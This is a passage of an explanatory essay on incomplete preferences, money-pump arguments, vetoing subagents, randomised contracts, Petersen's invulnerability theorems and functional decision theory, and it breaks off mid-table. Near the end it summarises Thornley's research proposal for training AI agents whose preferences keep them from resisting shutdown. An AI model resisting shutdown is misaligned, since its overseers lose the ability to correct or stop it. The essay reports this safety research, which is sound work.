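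N asks why either trader would settle for a strategy that does worse than taking the gain. Bob can reasonably answer that always accepting 0.8 would encourage people to offer him 0.8. But his refusals mean that he and Alice sometimes pass up a certain gain, even though both are capable, want the peppers and can make side payments. N's claim that such groups always take certain gains therefore also requires their members to have compatible ideas of fairness.

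This assumption can fail among people. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* compares two groups playing the ultimatum game, one of them Kenyan farmers. Nobody in either group accepted an offer of zero. The farmers were especially unlikely to accept low offers, and almost half refused 30 per cent of the money. Two people from different groups might miss out on a good deal by sincerely following their own standards.

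This loss is hard to avoid without giving people a reason to lie. Yudkowsky devised his rule after Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, proved that no bargaining solution can both capture every gain and give people no incentive to misreport their utilities. Yudkowsky accepts some waste and tries to keep it small.

His earlier version, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), does not use random refusals. Suppose Alice and Bob will get 8 each without cooperating. Alice thinks 12 each is fair, while Bob thinks 11 for her and 13 for him is fair. If Alice accepts Bob's proposal, she rewards him for claiming more. But she can safely accept 10 for herself and 11 for him, because he gets less than the 12 he would have got by agreeing to her split. Bob can accept this too, because Alice gets less than the 11 he considers fair for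 her. In general, each should accept an unfair bargain only if the other also does worse than under a fair one.

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes this principle by giving each player a utility function and a "fair set", the set of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited.

Armstrong suggested a less wasteful version in a comment on the 2013 post. Each person gets what the other considers fair for them. In Yudkowsky's example Alice would get 11 and Bob 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. The same method helps with the peppers:

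| | Alice expects | Bob expects | Peppers lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refuse anything they consider unfair | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bob accepts Alice's offer with probability just under 5/6 | just under 1 | about 0.67 | about 0.33 |
| Each gets what the other considers fair for them | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Under Armstrong's version, Alice cannot get more by claiming that she deserves more, because her share depends only on Bob's view. But she also loses nothing by claiming more, and each increase in her claim reduces Bob's share. One commenter objected that the rule therefore does nothing to stop her from claiming more out of even slight spite, or from threatening to claim more to make Bob change his own view.

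A small penalty for each increase in her claim would give Alice a reason to be moderate. Another commenter worked out that if both people use such penalties and choose them optimally, each gets almost exactly what the other considers fair for them. The more certain Alice and Bob are of each other's decisions, the smaller the penalties can be, and the closer they get to losing only a fifth of a pepper.

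## Contracts signed before the offers arrive

A side payment works only if one member owns something that another wants. Alice and Bob had nothing to give each other when they shared a larder, and neither do two people who share a pizza. But one person can still agree to let through an offer that the other wants, in return for the same favour on a different offer.

Wentworth and Lorell base their argument in *Why Not Subagents?* on a deal of this kind. Wentworth says his earlier market model went wrong because it let traders exchange goods but not sign contracts.

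### The pizza contract

David and John, named after Lorell and Wentworth, have to choose a pizza together. They switch to a new pizza only if both prefer it.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Utility to John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David would both switch from mushroom to pepperoni. But John vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. Their joint preferences are strongly incomplete because together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but don't rank anchovy against either.

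John and David sign a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on switches from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto on switches from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they now have a complete ranking of the pizzas, from most to least preferred: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

The post doesn't calculate what this contract is worth, but a small example shows when it helps. Suppose David and John will start with either mushroom or anchovy. They will get one offer, which will be anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy. Without a contract, they will refuse either offer.

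If the two starting pizzas are equally likely, David's expected utility without the contract is 2 and John's is 1.5. With the contract, they are equally likely to end up with anchovy or pepperoni, which raises David's expected utility to 2.5 and John's to 2.

The contract can also hurt one of them. If they start with anchovy three-quarters of the time, David gives up an anchovy pizza far more often than he gains one. John's expected utility rises from 1.25 to 2.5, but David's falls from 2.5 to 2.25, so David would refuse to sign.

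### Giving up a veto some of the time

Wentworth and Lorell solve this problem with a lottery. As soon as David and John sign, a random draw decides whether each of them loses his veto. The probabilities are chosen so that the contract doesn't change the overall chance of ending up with anchovy. The contract then only replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni ones, which both prefer.

In the example, this means that David waives his veto less often when they are more likely to start with anchovy:

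| Chance of starting with anchovy | John waives | David waives | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | always | always | 2 → 2.5 | 1.5 → 2 |
| 2/3 | always | always | 2.33 → 2.33 | 1.33 → 2.33 |
| 2/3 | always | half the time | 2.33 → 2.67 | 1.33 → 1.67 |
| 3/4 | always | always | 2.5 → 2.25 | 1.25 → 2.5 |
| 3/4 | always | a third of the time | 2.5 → 2.75 | 1.25 → 1.5 |

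If they are more likely to start with mushroom, John is the one who keeps his veto some of the time.

To draw up this contract, David and John need to know only how often each offer will come and that both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They don't need to know how strongly either of them feels about anchovy. The underlying principle, which decision theorists call stochastic dominance, is that moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones makes a gamble better if nothing else changes. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) examines this principle for agents whose preferences have gaps.

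Other contracts would also benefit both of them. When the chance of starting with anchovy is 2/3 and John always waives, both gain if David waives with any probability between 1/4 and 1. John prefers a higher probability and David a lower one. Nash's bargaining rule would set it at 5/8, which gives David a gain of 1/4 and John a gain of 1/2. Leaving the chance of anchovy unchanged gives each of them a gain of 1/3.

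### Three random offers

In the post, David and John might get three offers, each for a randomly chosen pizza, and can exchange whatever they have for it. Suppose they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the four pizzas they don't have. Their chances of ending up with each pizza, in sixty-fourths, are:

| | Both keep their vetoes | Both always waive | John always waives, David waives 2/3 of the time |
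|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| David's expected utility | 3.23 | 3.25 | 3.28 |
| John's expected utility | 3.23 | 3.34 | 3.28 |

The randomised contract works as Wentworth and Lorell describe. It moves 3/64 of probability from mushroom to pepperoni and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. But each agent gains only 3/64 of a unit, or about 0.05. Even without the contract, the agents will probably get a sausage pizza or an early offer of pepperoni, so their vetoes rarely leave them worse off.

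### The general argument

The same reasoning applies to any group with strongly incomplete preferences over finitely many options:

1. The group prefers B to A, and a third option C is unranked against both.
2. A contract can give the group a preference for C over A with one probability and for B over C with another. Raising the first probability makes the group end up with C more often, and raising the second makes it end up with C less often.
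3. Some pair of probabilities therefore leaves the frequency of C unchanged. To find one, we set both to 1. If C is now more frequent than it was originally, we lower the first probability until C returns to its old frequency. If C is less frequent, we lower the second.
4. The contract then moves probability from A to B, so every member expects to gain.
5. Members therefore have a reason to sign such contracts for as long as their preferences are strongly incomplete. Once they are not, the group has a utility function, as the earlier proof showed.

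Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable. A group's preferences might have many gaps of this kind, and Wentworth and Lorell don't say which contract the members would settle on. But if members can sign any contract they like, they would end up with one they could all improve on only if bargaining broke down.

One commenter objected that a group using the randomised contract can still miss the gain from moving from A to B. If offers of B for C come three times as often as offers of C for A, the group might accept C for A every time but B for C only a third of the time. It would then move from A to B only a third of the time, even when both offers come. Wentworth replied that he and Lorell never claimed this contract was the best. They need only one contract that improves on strong incompleteness to show that a group which misses no improvements cannot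 be strongly incomplete.

The reply is sound, but a group with a utility function can still miss a certain gain through short-sightedness, as Carol could with her skewers. Suppose the draw cancels David's veto but leaves John's. The only remaining gap is between mushroom and anchovy, so a utility function fits if it gives those two pizzas the same number. Yet if the pair have mushroom, John will still refuse to swap it for anchovy, even if someone is ready to trade them pepperoni for the anchovy.

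### When a worse pizza is worth more

Step 4 assumes that B is still better than A given what the group can trade each for. This is safe with three random offers, because a sausage pizza is equally likely to be offered whichever other pizza David and John have. The assumption can fail when offers are for specific swaps, such as sausage for mushroom.

Suppose nobody wants their pepperoni pizza, but at each opportunity to trade there is a 1/10 chance that a vegetarian will offer them sausage for mushroom. With n opportunities left, a mushroom pizza is worth 4 − 3 × 0.9ⁿ to David and 4 − 2 × 0.9ⁿ to John. A pepperoni pizza is worth 2 to David and 3 to John.

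| Opportunities left | David prefers | John prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | mushroom | mushroom |
| 4 to 6 | mushroom | pepperoni |
| 3 or fewer | pepperoni | pepperoni |

A contract that replaced mushroom with pepperoni would hurt both members at first and help both later. Wentworth and Lorell address this by replacing each pizza's utility with its value to each member at a given time, including what they might later trade it for. These values also change when the members learn something, such as that fewer vegetarians are around than they thought. The contract would therefore have to specify a policy for responding to time and new information rather than a fixed ranking.

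That makes the conclusion weaker than it first appears. As one commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* pointed out, the ranking that the contract produces is then partly a forecast, and the group will revise it whenever the forecast changes. The group would behave like a utility maximiser from one moment to the next, but it would have no reason to protect its current ranking from change. All that lasts is the original, incomplete ranking. (The commenter added that a group able to influence which offers it gets might try to keep them predictable, and so end up with a more stable ranking.)

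### Planning ahead, but only once

David and John are also inconsistent. Each thinks carefully about future offers when he signs the contract, but looks only at the pizza in front of him when an offer comes. Wentworth and Lorell call this "inconsistent myopia" and give two ways to make sense of it. A designer may have done the planning by setting a system's preferences before it starts trading, and evolution or the training process that adjusts a neural network could have the same effect. Alternatively, the members could also look ahead when they trade, using the values that change over time.

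The second answer is open to Thornley's objection that a chooser who looks ahead can avoid the loss without completing its preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports this view with theorems. But looking ahead helps less when two people with separate interests choose together. Suppose David and John have a mushroom pizza and know that someone will offer anchovy for it today and pepperoni for the anchovy tomorrow. John can see that David will veto tomorrow's switch, because David likes anchovy better than pepperoni. So John vetoes today's switch to avoid being left with anchovy, and they keep the mushroom pizza, although both would rather have pepperoni.

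David could promise not to block tomorrow's offer, but once they have the anchovy pizza he gains by breaking his promise, so the contract solves the problem only if something makes him keep it.

### Different forecasts

The probabilities in the contract depend on how often each offer will come, and David and John may disagree about that. Wentworth and Lorell concede that there may then be no probabilities that both find attractive.

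In the one-offer example, David expects to gain if the chance that the contract gives him an anchovy pizza is more than half the chance that it takes one away. John expects to gain if the chance that it gives him pepperoni instead of anchovy is more than half the chance that it gives him anchovy instead of mushroom. Both can expect to gain even if they disagree somewhat about the chances. For example, if David thinks there is a 3/4 chance of starting with anchovy and John thinks the chance is 1/2, both expect to gain from a contract in which John always waives and David waives 60 per cent of the time.

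No contract works if David thinks the chance is 9/10 and John still thinks it is 1/2. David would want John to waive more than 4½ times as often as David does, and John would agree to no more than twice as often.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make the deal work. This is easy with money. Suppose a dollar is worth one unit of utility to each of them. Every switch under the contract gives one of them 2 units and takes 1 from the other, so the one who gains can pay the other $1.50. Each then comes out 50 cents ahead whichever pizza they start with, so their forecasts no longer matter.

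But they could make the same payment when the offer arrives, without signing anything in advance. Using money to settle the disagreement therefore turns the contract back into a side payment. The contract is most useful to members who can't pay each other, but they will also find it hardest to agree when their forecasts differ.

### Irreversible choices and the rescue boat

The contract assumes that the group can get from A to C and from C to B. One commenter gave an example where it can't. In it, David is dead and John is in prison, and both would have agreed that it is better for John to be free. The third option is that David is alive and John is dead, and neither man would trade his own life for the other's. These preferences have the same structure as those about mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, but the group can't get from prison to freedom through the third option, because death is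 irreversible.

Another commenter replied that irreversibility matters here only because it prevents certain offers from being made. If nobody ever happened to offer pepperoni for anchovy, the effect would be the same. The gap would then make no difference to what the pair do, and an observer could describe their trades with a utility function. Wentworth agreed that the argument needs the relevant offers to have some chance of being made. If they have none, a weaker version of the argument still holds, in which the group can complete its preferences without losing anything but gains nothing by doing so.

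This reply protects the theorem by limiting it. A group has a reason to fill only those gaps that stand between it and something better. If many of its choices are permanent, it may have few such gaps, and its preferences could remain incomplete indefinitely without costing it anything. (The first commenter thought that such choices were common, and mentioned how to live one's life and what kind of society to live in.)

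The commenter then changed the example so that David and John are both slowly dying on a desert island, and a boat may come with room for only one of them. Neither would agree that the other should go. The commenter expected bargaining to break down and one of them to kill the other, which would settle the matter arbitrarily.

The second commenter replied that this was a conflict between two goals, not a case of strong incompleteness. That seems right, but the boat raises a problem for contracts. If a fight would leave each man with a 40 per cent chance of survival, because both might die, they would do better to agree in advance to toss a coin for the seat. Once the coin is tossed, though, the loser has nothing to lose by fighting. A randomised contract always risks leaving someone who wishes he had not signed it, and nobody can enforce it on a desert island.

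A third commenter suggested trading earlier, by replacing "John is dead" with "John will die tomorrow". The pair can still reverse that, but someone must be able to make John keep his word until then.

### The cost of making a deal

Contracts take time and effort. One commenter asked what happens if members dislike making deals or object to deciding by lottery. Members might then prefer to leave their preferences incomplete.

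One could include these burdens in each member's utilities, but the contract would then no longer be a pure gain. In the example with three random offers, David and John each gain about 0.05 from the randomised contract, on a scale where getting a pepperoni pizza instead of a mushroom one is worth 1 to each of them. Either of them will refuse to sign if reading the contract bothers him a twentieth as much as getting mushroom instead of pepperoni. The case for a contract is stronger if it will apply to hundreds of offers, because they need to sign it only once.

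Another commenter doubted that members would sign even if contracts were free, citing the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. The theorem concerns a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an object. Each has a reason to misstate that valuation to get a better price. As a result, if it is uncertain which of them values the object more, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever the buyer values it more, unless an outsider subsidises them.

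This is less of a threat to a contract that keeps the chance of anchovy constant, because the probabilities depend on the offers, not on what David and John say about their tastes. David gains nothing by exaggerating how much he loves anchovy if both men have agreed to use that rule. But he may argue for a different rule that gives him more. Members of a larger group who don't know one another's rankings would also first have to find out which changes they all want.

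### The challenge to economists

Wentworth and Lorell gave their post an alternative title for economists, "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences". In a complete market, people can buy and sell a claim on any possible future event, so they can write whatever contract they need. If the argument is right, such a market should have a representative agent. Most economists deny that real markets have one, and Wentworth and Lorell ask them, "why aren't you rich yet?"

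If traders' vetoes make a market's preferences strongly incomplete, the reasoning goes, some contract would make all the traders better off. A third party could arrange it and charge a share of the gain. Wentworth and Lorell expect most of the work to be designing contracts whose benefits are obvious to ordinary people, and then selling them. So either the market has a representative agent, whose utility function economists should be able to describe, or someone could make money by arranging such contracts.

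A commenter imagined an entrepreneur doing this for residents of the San Francisco Bay Area who keep blocking one another's building projects. Each resident would promise, with some probability, not to object to a project. For example, suppose Alice, Bob and Carol can each veto any of four projects. Two of the projects are next door to Alice, one is next door to Bob and one is next door to Carol. Each project makes the person next door 3 units worse off and each of the others 2 units better off.

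With vetoes, nobody builds anything. If all three gave up their vetoes, Bob and Carol would gain 3 units each and Alice would lose 2. But if Alice gave up her veto on only one of the two projects next to her, chosen by a coin toss, all three would gain 1 unit each. The entrepreneur could keep part of these gains.

An entrepreneur can't earn more from a contract than it is worth to the people who sign it. David and John's three random offers would yield less than a tenth of a unit in total. Someone would also have to estimate how often each offer will come, explain the lottery to both men and make sure they keep to the result. If that costs more than a tenth of a unit, their preferences will stay incomplete because no entrepreneur could profit by completing them.

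## Foresight in place of a contract

David and John needed a contract because each looked only at the pizza in front of him when an offer came. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley argued that they missed out on the pepperoni pizza because of this short-sightedness, not because of the gaps in their preferences. He had already written in *There are no coherence theorems* that money-pump arguments rest on substantive assumptions, and that one of these is probably false.

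The objection is easiest to test on one person with the same preference gaps. Suppose Carol eats alone and judges pizzas by two utility functions, David's and John's. She prefers one pizza to another only if it scores at least as high on both functions and higher on at least one.

| | Mushroom with a slice missing | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
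| Second function | 1.9 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Carol prefers pepperoni to mushroom, and a whole mushroom pizza to one with a slice missing. She does not rank anchovy against any of the others.

### The Caprice Rule

Thornley's rule for choosers like Carol takes its name from a similar rule by Brian Weatherson for people with several probability functions. It has two parts:

- Do not make a sequence of trades with result X if another available sequence has a result Y that scores at least as high on every one of your utility functions and higher on at least one.
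- Choose arbitrarily or at random among the sequences that remain.

Suppose Carol has a mushroom pizza (A, in Thornley's notation) and knows she can trade it for anchovy (B) and then trade the anchovy for pepperoni (A+). She can end up with any of the three. Pepperoni ranks above mushroom on both functions, so the rule forbids keeping the mushroom pizza. It allows anchovy and pepperoni, so she makes the first trade and can then either keep the anchovy or trade it for pepperoni.

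Suppose the second offer is a mushroom pizza with a slice missing (A−). Carol prefers the whole mushroom pizza she started with, so she may keep it or trade it for the anchovy pizza and stop there, but she may not make both trades. Once she has the anchovy pizza, her preferences alone would allow the second trade, but she refuses it because she remembers that she could have kept a whole mushroom pizza.

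| Rule | Second offer is pepperoni | Second offer is mushroom with a slice missing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep what you have unless the new pizza is better | Mushroom | Mushroom |
| Toss a coin between unranked pizzas | Mushroom half the time, anchovy and pepperoni a quarter each | Mushroom half the time, anchovy and the damaged pizza a quarter each |
| Caprice Rule | Anchovy or pepperoni | Mushroom or anchovy |

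Some philosophers object to this use of memory because they think it is irrational for a preference between two options to depend on past events. Thornley replies that this matters little to someone designing an AI system. The designer only needs to know whether a system can make a plan and stick to it, and it clearly can.

### Foreseen and unforeseen offers

Thornley argues that if Carol foresees the second offer, the Caprice Rule gets her the gain without a contract. If she does not foresee it, he argues, she never learns what she missed, so the loss gives her no reason to change her preferences. Johan Gustafsson's definition of a money-pump argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) supports the first half of this reasoning. He requires the argument to show that an agent would pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which decision problem she faced.

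Wentworth replied that an agent often knows roughly which offers to expect. Thornley extended the rule to cover this. Suppose that if Carol takes the anchovy pizza, someone will then offer her pepperoni with probability r, and she plans to accept. Taking the anchovy pizza gives her an expected score of 3 − r on the first function and 1 + 2r on the second, while keeping the mushroom pizza gives her 1 and 2.

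If r is 0.7, trading gives Carol 2.3 and 2.4, so the rule requires her to trade. If r is 0.3, trading gives her 2.7 and 1.6, which she does not rank against keeping the mushroom pizza, so she may do either. The threshold is r = 1/2. Carol can therefore use a rough forecast without completing her preferences. She may sometimes miss a gain by keeping the mushroom pizza when a pepperoni offer would have followed, but that gain was not certain.

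This calculation averages each function over the possible results, and philosophers disagree about whether a chooser whose preferences have gaps must compare gambles this way. Suppose Carol faces the one-offer example, in which she is equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and can commit herself to the swaps in David and John's contract. Both her average scores would rise, as David's and John's expected utilities did. But whichever pizza she starts with, a swap would only replace it with one she does not rank against it.

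Francis and Gustafsson discuss a principle called Statewise Maximality, which would let Carol see no advantage in the commitment, since not committing never gives her a pizza she likes less. They argue against it and for stochastic dominance, which requires her to prefer the commitment because it replaces a chance of mushroom with an equal chance of pepperoni. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* gives a further reason to distrust comparisons made case by case. It argues that any plausible theory for agents with gaps will violate transitivity if it forbids them to disprefer an option that never does worse than another. (The article also holds that gaps alone expose an agent to money pumps, which Thornley denies for agents that remember what they turned down.)

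### Planning for a short-sighted agent

Wentworth and Lorell can still appeal to a designer who looks ahead for an agent that does not. Thornley accepts that a designer or a training process might complete an agent's preferences in this way. But he points out that the usual coherence argument was about advanced agents fixing their own preferences, whatever their designers wanted.

He also gives a case in which the designer's foresight seems not to help. The agent will face one of two situations, each with probability 1/2, and cannot tell them apart. In both, it chooses between A and B, which it does not rank. In one situation, choosing B leads to an offer of A+. In the other, choosing A leads to an offer of B+. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of a dominated result, meaning one worse than something else it could have had, is

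½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½.

Committing the agent to A or to B changes p but not the answer. If the first situation has probability 0.6 instead, committing the agent to B lowers the chance of a dominated result to 0.4. To lower it further, the designer would have to give the agent foresight so that it could follow the Caprice Rule.

But the designer can still improve the agent's results by completing other parts of its ranking. Suppose the agent chooses A half the time and always refuses the second offer, because it does not rank A+ against B or B+ against A. It ends up with A and B half the time each. If the designer makes it prefer A+ to B and B+ to A, it ends up with each of the four options a quarter of the time. Half of its results are still dominated, but A+ has replaced some of the As and B+ some of the Bs. The example is therefore consistent with Wentworth and Lorell's claim that some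 commitment would improve matters. Thornley himself notes that minimising the chance of a dominated result is not always best.

### What Petersen proves

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves results for a rule much like Thornley's. It builds on Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The chooser first removes every option she likes less than another available one. She then removes any option she considers exactly as good as one she has removed. For example, if she likes mushroom less than pepperoni and considers tuna exactly as good as mushroom, she removes mushroom and then tuna, even if she has never ranked tuna against pepperoni.

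Her preferences in that example are not transitive, but Bradley requires only Suzumura consistency, which forbids any cycle in which each option is at least as good as the one before and at least one is strictly better. He proves that Strong Maximality always leaves her at least one option to choose if and only if her preferences meet this condition.

Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies Bradley's test to whole plans and adds a tie-breaker. The agent may follow a plan if it passes the test among the plans still open and no other plan that passes was more choiceworthy earlier. When Carol has anchovy and could trade it for the damaged mushroom pizza, both options pass. But the damaged pizza failed at the start, when she could have kept an undamaged one, so she keeps the anchovy. The tie-breaker never makes her choose something she likes less than another available option.

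Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain. His rule achieves this for three ways of planning:

| | How the agent plans | Where the result holds |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | At each step, it picks a plan that looks acceptable from there | Known offers, and uncertain ones if the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards |
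| Sophisticated | It works backwards from the last choice | Known and uncertain offers, without that restriction |
| Resolute | It picks a plan at the start and sticks to it | Known and uncertain offers, almost by definition |

For uncertain offers, the proofs also assume that the agent's preferences stay the same and it values a plan by averaging over the plan's possible outcomes. The tie-breaker is necessary because a sophisticated agent using Strong Maximality alone can still miss a sure gain, as Petersen shows.

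These theorems count against the claim that any single agent with incomplete preferences must sometimes pass up a certain gain. Wentworth had suspected that Thornley's examples worked only because they involved so few possible trades. But Petersen's proofs don't limit the number of choices or offers, so adding more of them does not by itself undermine the proofs.

### Does the agent complete its preferences as it goes?

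A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* objected that the Caprice Rule only delays the point at which an agent's preferences become complete. Each time Carol chooses between unranked pizzas, she has to remember what she turned down, and this limits what she may choose later. After enough choices, she might behave exactly like someone with a complete ranking. Thornley agreed that this could happen once she had faced a wide enough range of options, but said it might take a very long time or never happen.

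Thornley was more worried that an agent has no reason to protect its gaps. An agent that prefers x to y will want to keep that preference, because otherwise it might choose y, but an agent with a gap between x and y loses nothing by its present standards if it starts to prefer x. He called this a serious limitation. As one remedy, he considered training the agent to value keeping its current pattern of preferences, though he would not want to rely on this.

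Petersen calls gradual completion "trammelling" and argues that it does not happen when the agent knows the possible offers in advance. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach. But its choice was arbitrary, and walking towards the hay does not mean it prefers hay to water.

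Unexpected offers are harder to handle. Suppose Carol gives up mushroom for anchovy, thinking that this is her last choice, and someone then offers her a damaged mushroom pizza in exchange for the anchovy. She has to refuse to avoid ending up with something worse than she gave up. In this case, she acts as if she preferred the anchovy to the damaged mushroom pizza, although she does not rank them.

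Petersen proves that this has a limit. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes. Carol might compare pizzas only if they have the same topping, and then prefer the one with more slices. However many unexpected offers she gets, the largest pizza with each topping will remain an acceptable choice, so she never ranks the toppings.

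This proof assumes that comparability is transitive, but under David and John's shared preferences it is not. Sausage is comparable with both mushroom and anchovy, because both men like it best, but mushroom and anchovy are not comparable with each other. A single option that everyone likes best is enough to prevent the options from being divided into separate classes of comparable options.

Wentworth also doubted that the argument about the mule helps. In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he said the argument only moves the completion to the start, because once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as if it had a complete ranking that fits the plan. Someone who wants an AI system to stay neutral about being switched off cares about what the system does, not about which other plans it could have picked.

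Petersen replied that an agent that chose anchovy over pepperoni once might choose pepperoni the next time. A tie would explain that, but an agent that considered the two equally good would always choose anchovy with extra anchovy over pepperoni, and Carol sometimes won't. One series of choices may therefore fit a utility function even if many series do not. The two men agreed that the behaviour people want from a system that allows shutdown implies a gap in its preferences that shows in its choices. Petersen had not yet proved that an agent using his rule would keep such a gap while also meeting Thornley's other requirements.

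### From one chooser to two

Petersen notes that building a group from several agents is different from building one agent whose preferences have gaps. Wentworth expects the two to behave alike. He thinks wherever the members of a group would make a deal to fill a gap, a single agent with the same preferences would bind itself in the same way, but he says he has never worked through the mathematics.

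David and John together have the same preferences as Carol, but even when they foresee both offers, John blocks the trade for anchovy. He expects David to block the trade for pepperoni, which would leave John with a pizza he likes less than the original one. Carol can safely make the first trade because, even if she stops at anchovy, she won't have a pizza she likes less than her original one.

The same thing happens in any veto group whose members care only about the final result, if the only route from the starting option to a better one passes through a middle option that the group ranks against neither. Some member prefers the middle option to the final one and will veto the second trade. Everyone foresees this, so they know the first trade would leave them with the middle option. Some member prefers the starting option to the middle one and vetoes the first trade. The group therefore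 stays at the starting option, as it did when its members were short-sighted.

Foresight helps when every member wants the last trade, because then nobody has a reason to block it. This is the case, for example, when someone is sure to offer sausage in exchange for mushroom.

The pair could follow the Caprice Rule together. It would forbid keeping the mushroom pizza but allow either anchovy or pepperoni. If they chose between these by a fair coin toss, David's expected utility would rise from 1 to 2.5, while John's would stay at 2. If they chose anchovy more than half the time, John would do worse than if he had kept his veto. The rule would even let them swap mushroom for anchovy when they expected no second offer, since as a pair they do not rank the two. Each man would have to give up his veto to follow the rule, so they would need the kind of agreement that foresight was supposed to replace.

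John does not need to be certain that David will keep his promise. If he thinks David will allow the second trade with probability q, the first trade is worth 1 + 2q to him, so he should accept it if q is more than 1/2. Carol made the same calculation about an uncertain offer, but her chance depended on what strangers would bring her, while John's depends on whether David will give up a pizza he likes better. David gains 1 unit by breaking his promise, so John can rely on him if David would lose more than that by breaking it, or if John has some other reason to trust him.

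Thornley is interested in single agents, and in 2025 he described how incomplete preferences might produce AI systems that do not resist shutdown. He proposes training an agent to have preferences only between possible futures in which shutdown comes after the same number of steps. It would have no preference between futures of different lengths, however much one of them was improved, and would choose between them at random. Developers would train this by giving the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing futures of the same length, and would keep it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. Thornley proves that, together with some further conditions, such preferences would make the agent act as if it could not affect its chance of shutdown at any moment. It would then have no reason to give anything up to prevent or hasten shutdown, but could still pursue goals effectively. To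 keep the missing preferences from exposing the agent to money pumps, he relies on it making plans and sticking to them. He presents the proposal as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to make agents do what people want or to make them reliably averse to resisting shutdown. He and his colleagues found that the training method worked on some simple reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards.

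## Logical decision theory: taking gains without payment or contract

In Soares's last example, the traders cannot pay each other. Someone will toss a fair coin and offer the market one of two trades. On heads, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1. On tails, Bob gains $1,000,000 and Alice loses $1. Both know this in advance. N says smart traders will agree to accept whichever trade comes up.

Each of them then expects to gain ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1 = $499,999.50. The pair's total wealth rises by $999,999 however the coin lands. But once it has landed, the person who would lose a dollar and get nothing in return can veto, and the pair would then miss a certain gain.

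The winner will always want the trade, so what matters is what each trader would do after losing the toss. Before the toss, their expected gains are:

| | Bob would accept a loss | Bob would veto a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Alice would accept a loss | $499,999.50 each | Alice −$0.50, Bob $500,000 |
| Alice would veto a loss | Alice $500,000, Bob −$0.50 | $0 each |

Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever Bob does, Alice gets 50 cents more by vetoing her losses, and the same is true for Bob. If both veto their losses, they get nothing.

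### What it takes to agree

If a court will enforce the agreement that N has in mind, it is a contract like David and John's, and any trader who wants money would sign it. Alice and Bob also have no difficulty if each must cast a single vote on both trades before the toss. If Bob votes no, Alice's vote makes no difference, and if he votes yes, voting yes is worth $499,999.50 to her.

Suppose instead that Alice and Bob shake hands on the deal and nobody will enforce it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a similar problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers her a lift if she will pay $1,000 when they reach the city. The driver cannot make her pay, but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. A passenger who will see no reason to pay once she is safe cannot honestly promise to, so the driver leaves her behind.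 Alice and Bob are each both passenger and driver, because each has to make a believable promise and judge the other's.

Alice and Bob may never have spoken, and each may know only the offers and something about how the other thinks. Logical decision theory is meant to help in this case, and also when they have made promises that nothing enforces. It is a family of theories on which an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. If Bob reasons exactly as Alice does, she chooses as if she were setting his decision as well as her own.

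### The loser's choice

Suppose Alice and Bob have had no contact, but they reason in exactly the same way and know it. The coin has come up tails, so Alice can accept and lose $1, or veto and lose nothing.

If she follows causal decision theory, she considers only what her choice will cause. Accepting costs her $1 and causes nothing good, so she vetoes.

If Alice follows evidential decision theory, she makes the choice that would be the best news, given everything she knows. This sometimes leads to cooperation, as in a prisoner's dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares describe between psychological twins in separate rooms. Each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An evidential agent cooperates because her cooperating is evidence that her twin does too. Alice's accepting would likewise be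 evidence that Bob would have accepted on heads. But she already knows the coin came up tails, so this news is worth nothing to her, and she vetoes.

Functional decision theory is Yudkowsky and Soares's version of logical decision theory. Its followers ask which output of their decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. When Alice learns that she has lost, she still takes the possibility of heads into account. She uses the information only to identify that she is choosing the procedure's response to losing. She accepts because, if that response is to accept, Bob also accepts on heads and the expected gain is $499,999.50, whereas the expected gain from a veto is zero.

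An updateless agent, an idea associated with the researcher Wei Dai, chooses a complete policy using the probabilities she had before she learned anything. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they too prefer to define their theory over policies, but that this matters only in some problems with several agents. The million-dollar case is one of them. Alice and Bob could share any of four policies:

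| Shared policy | Expected gain to each |
|---|---|
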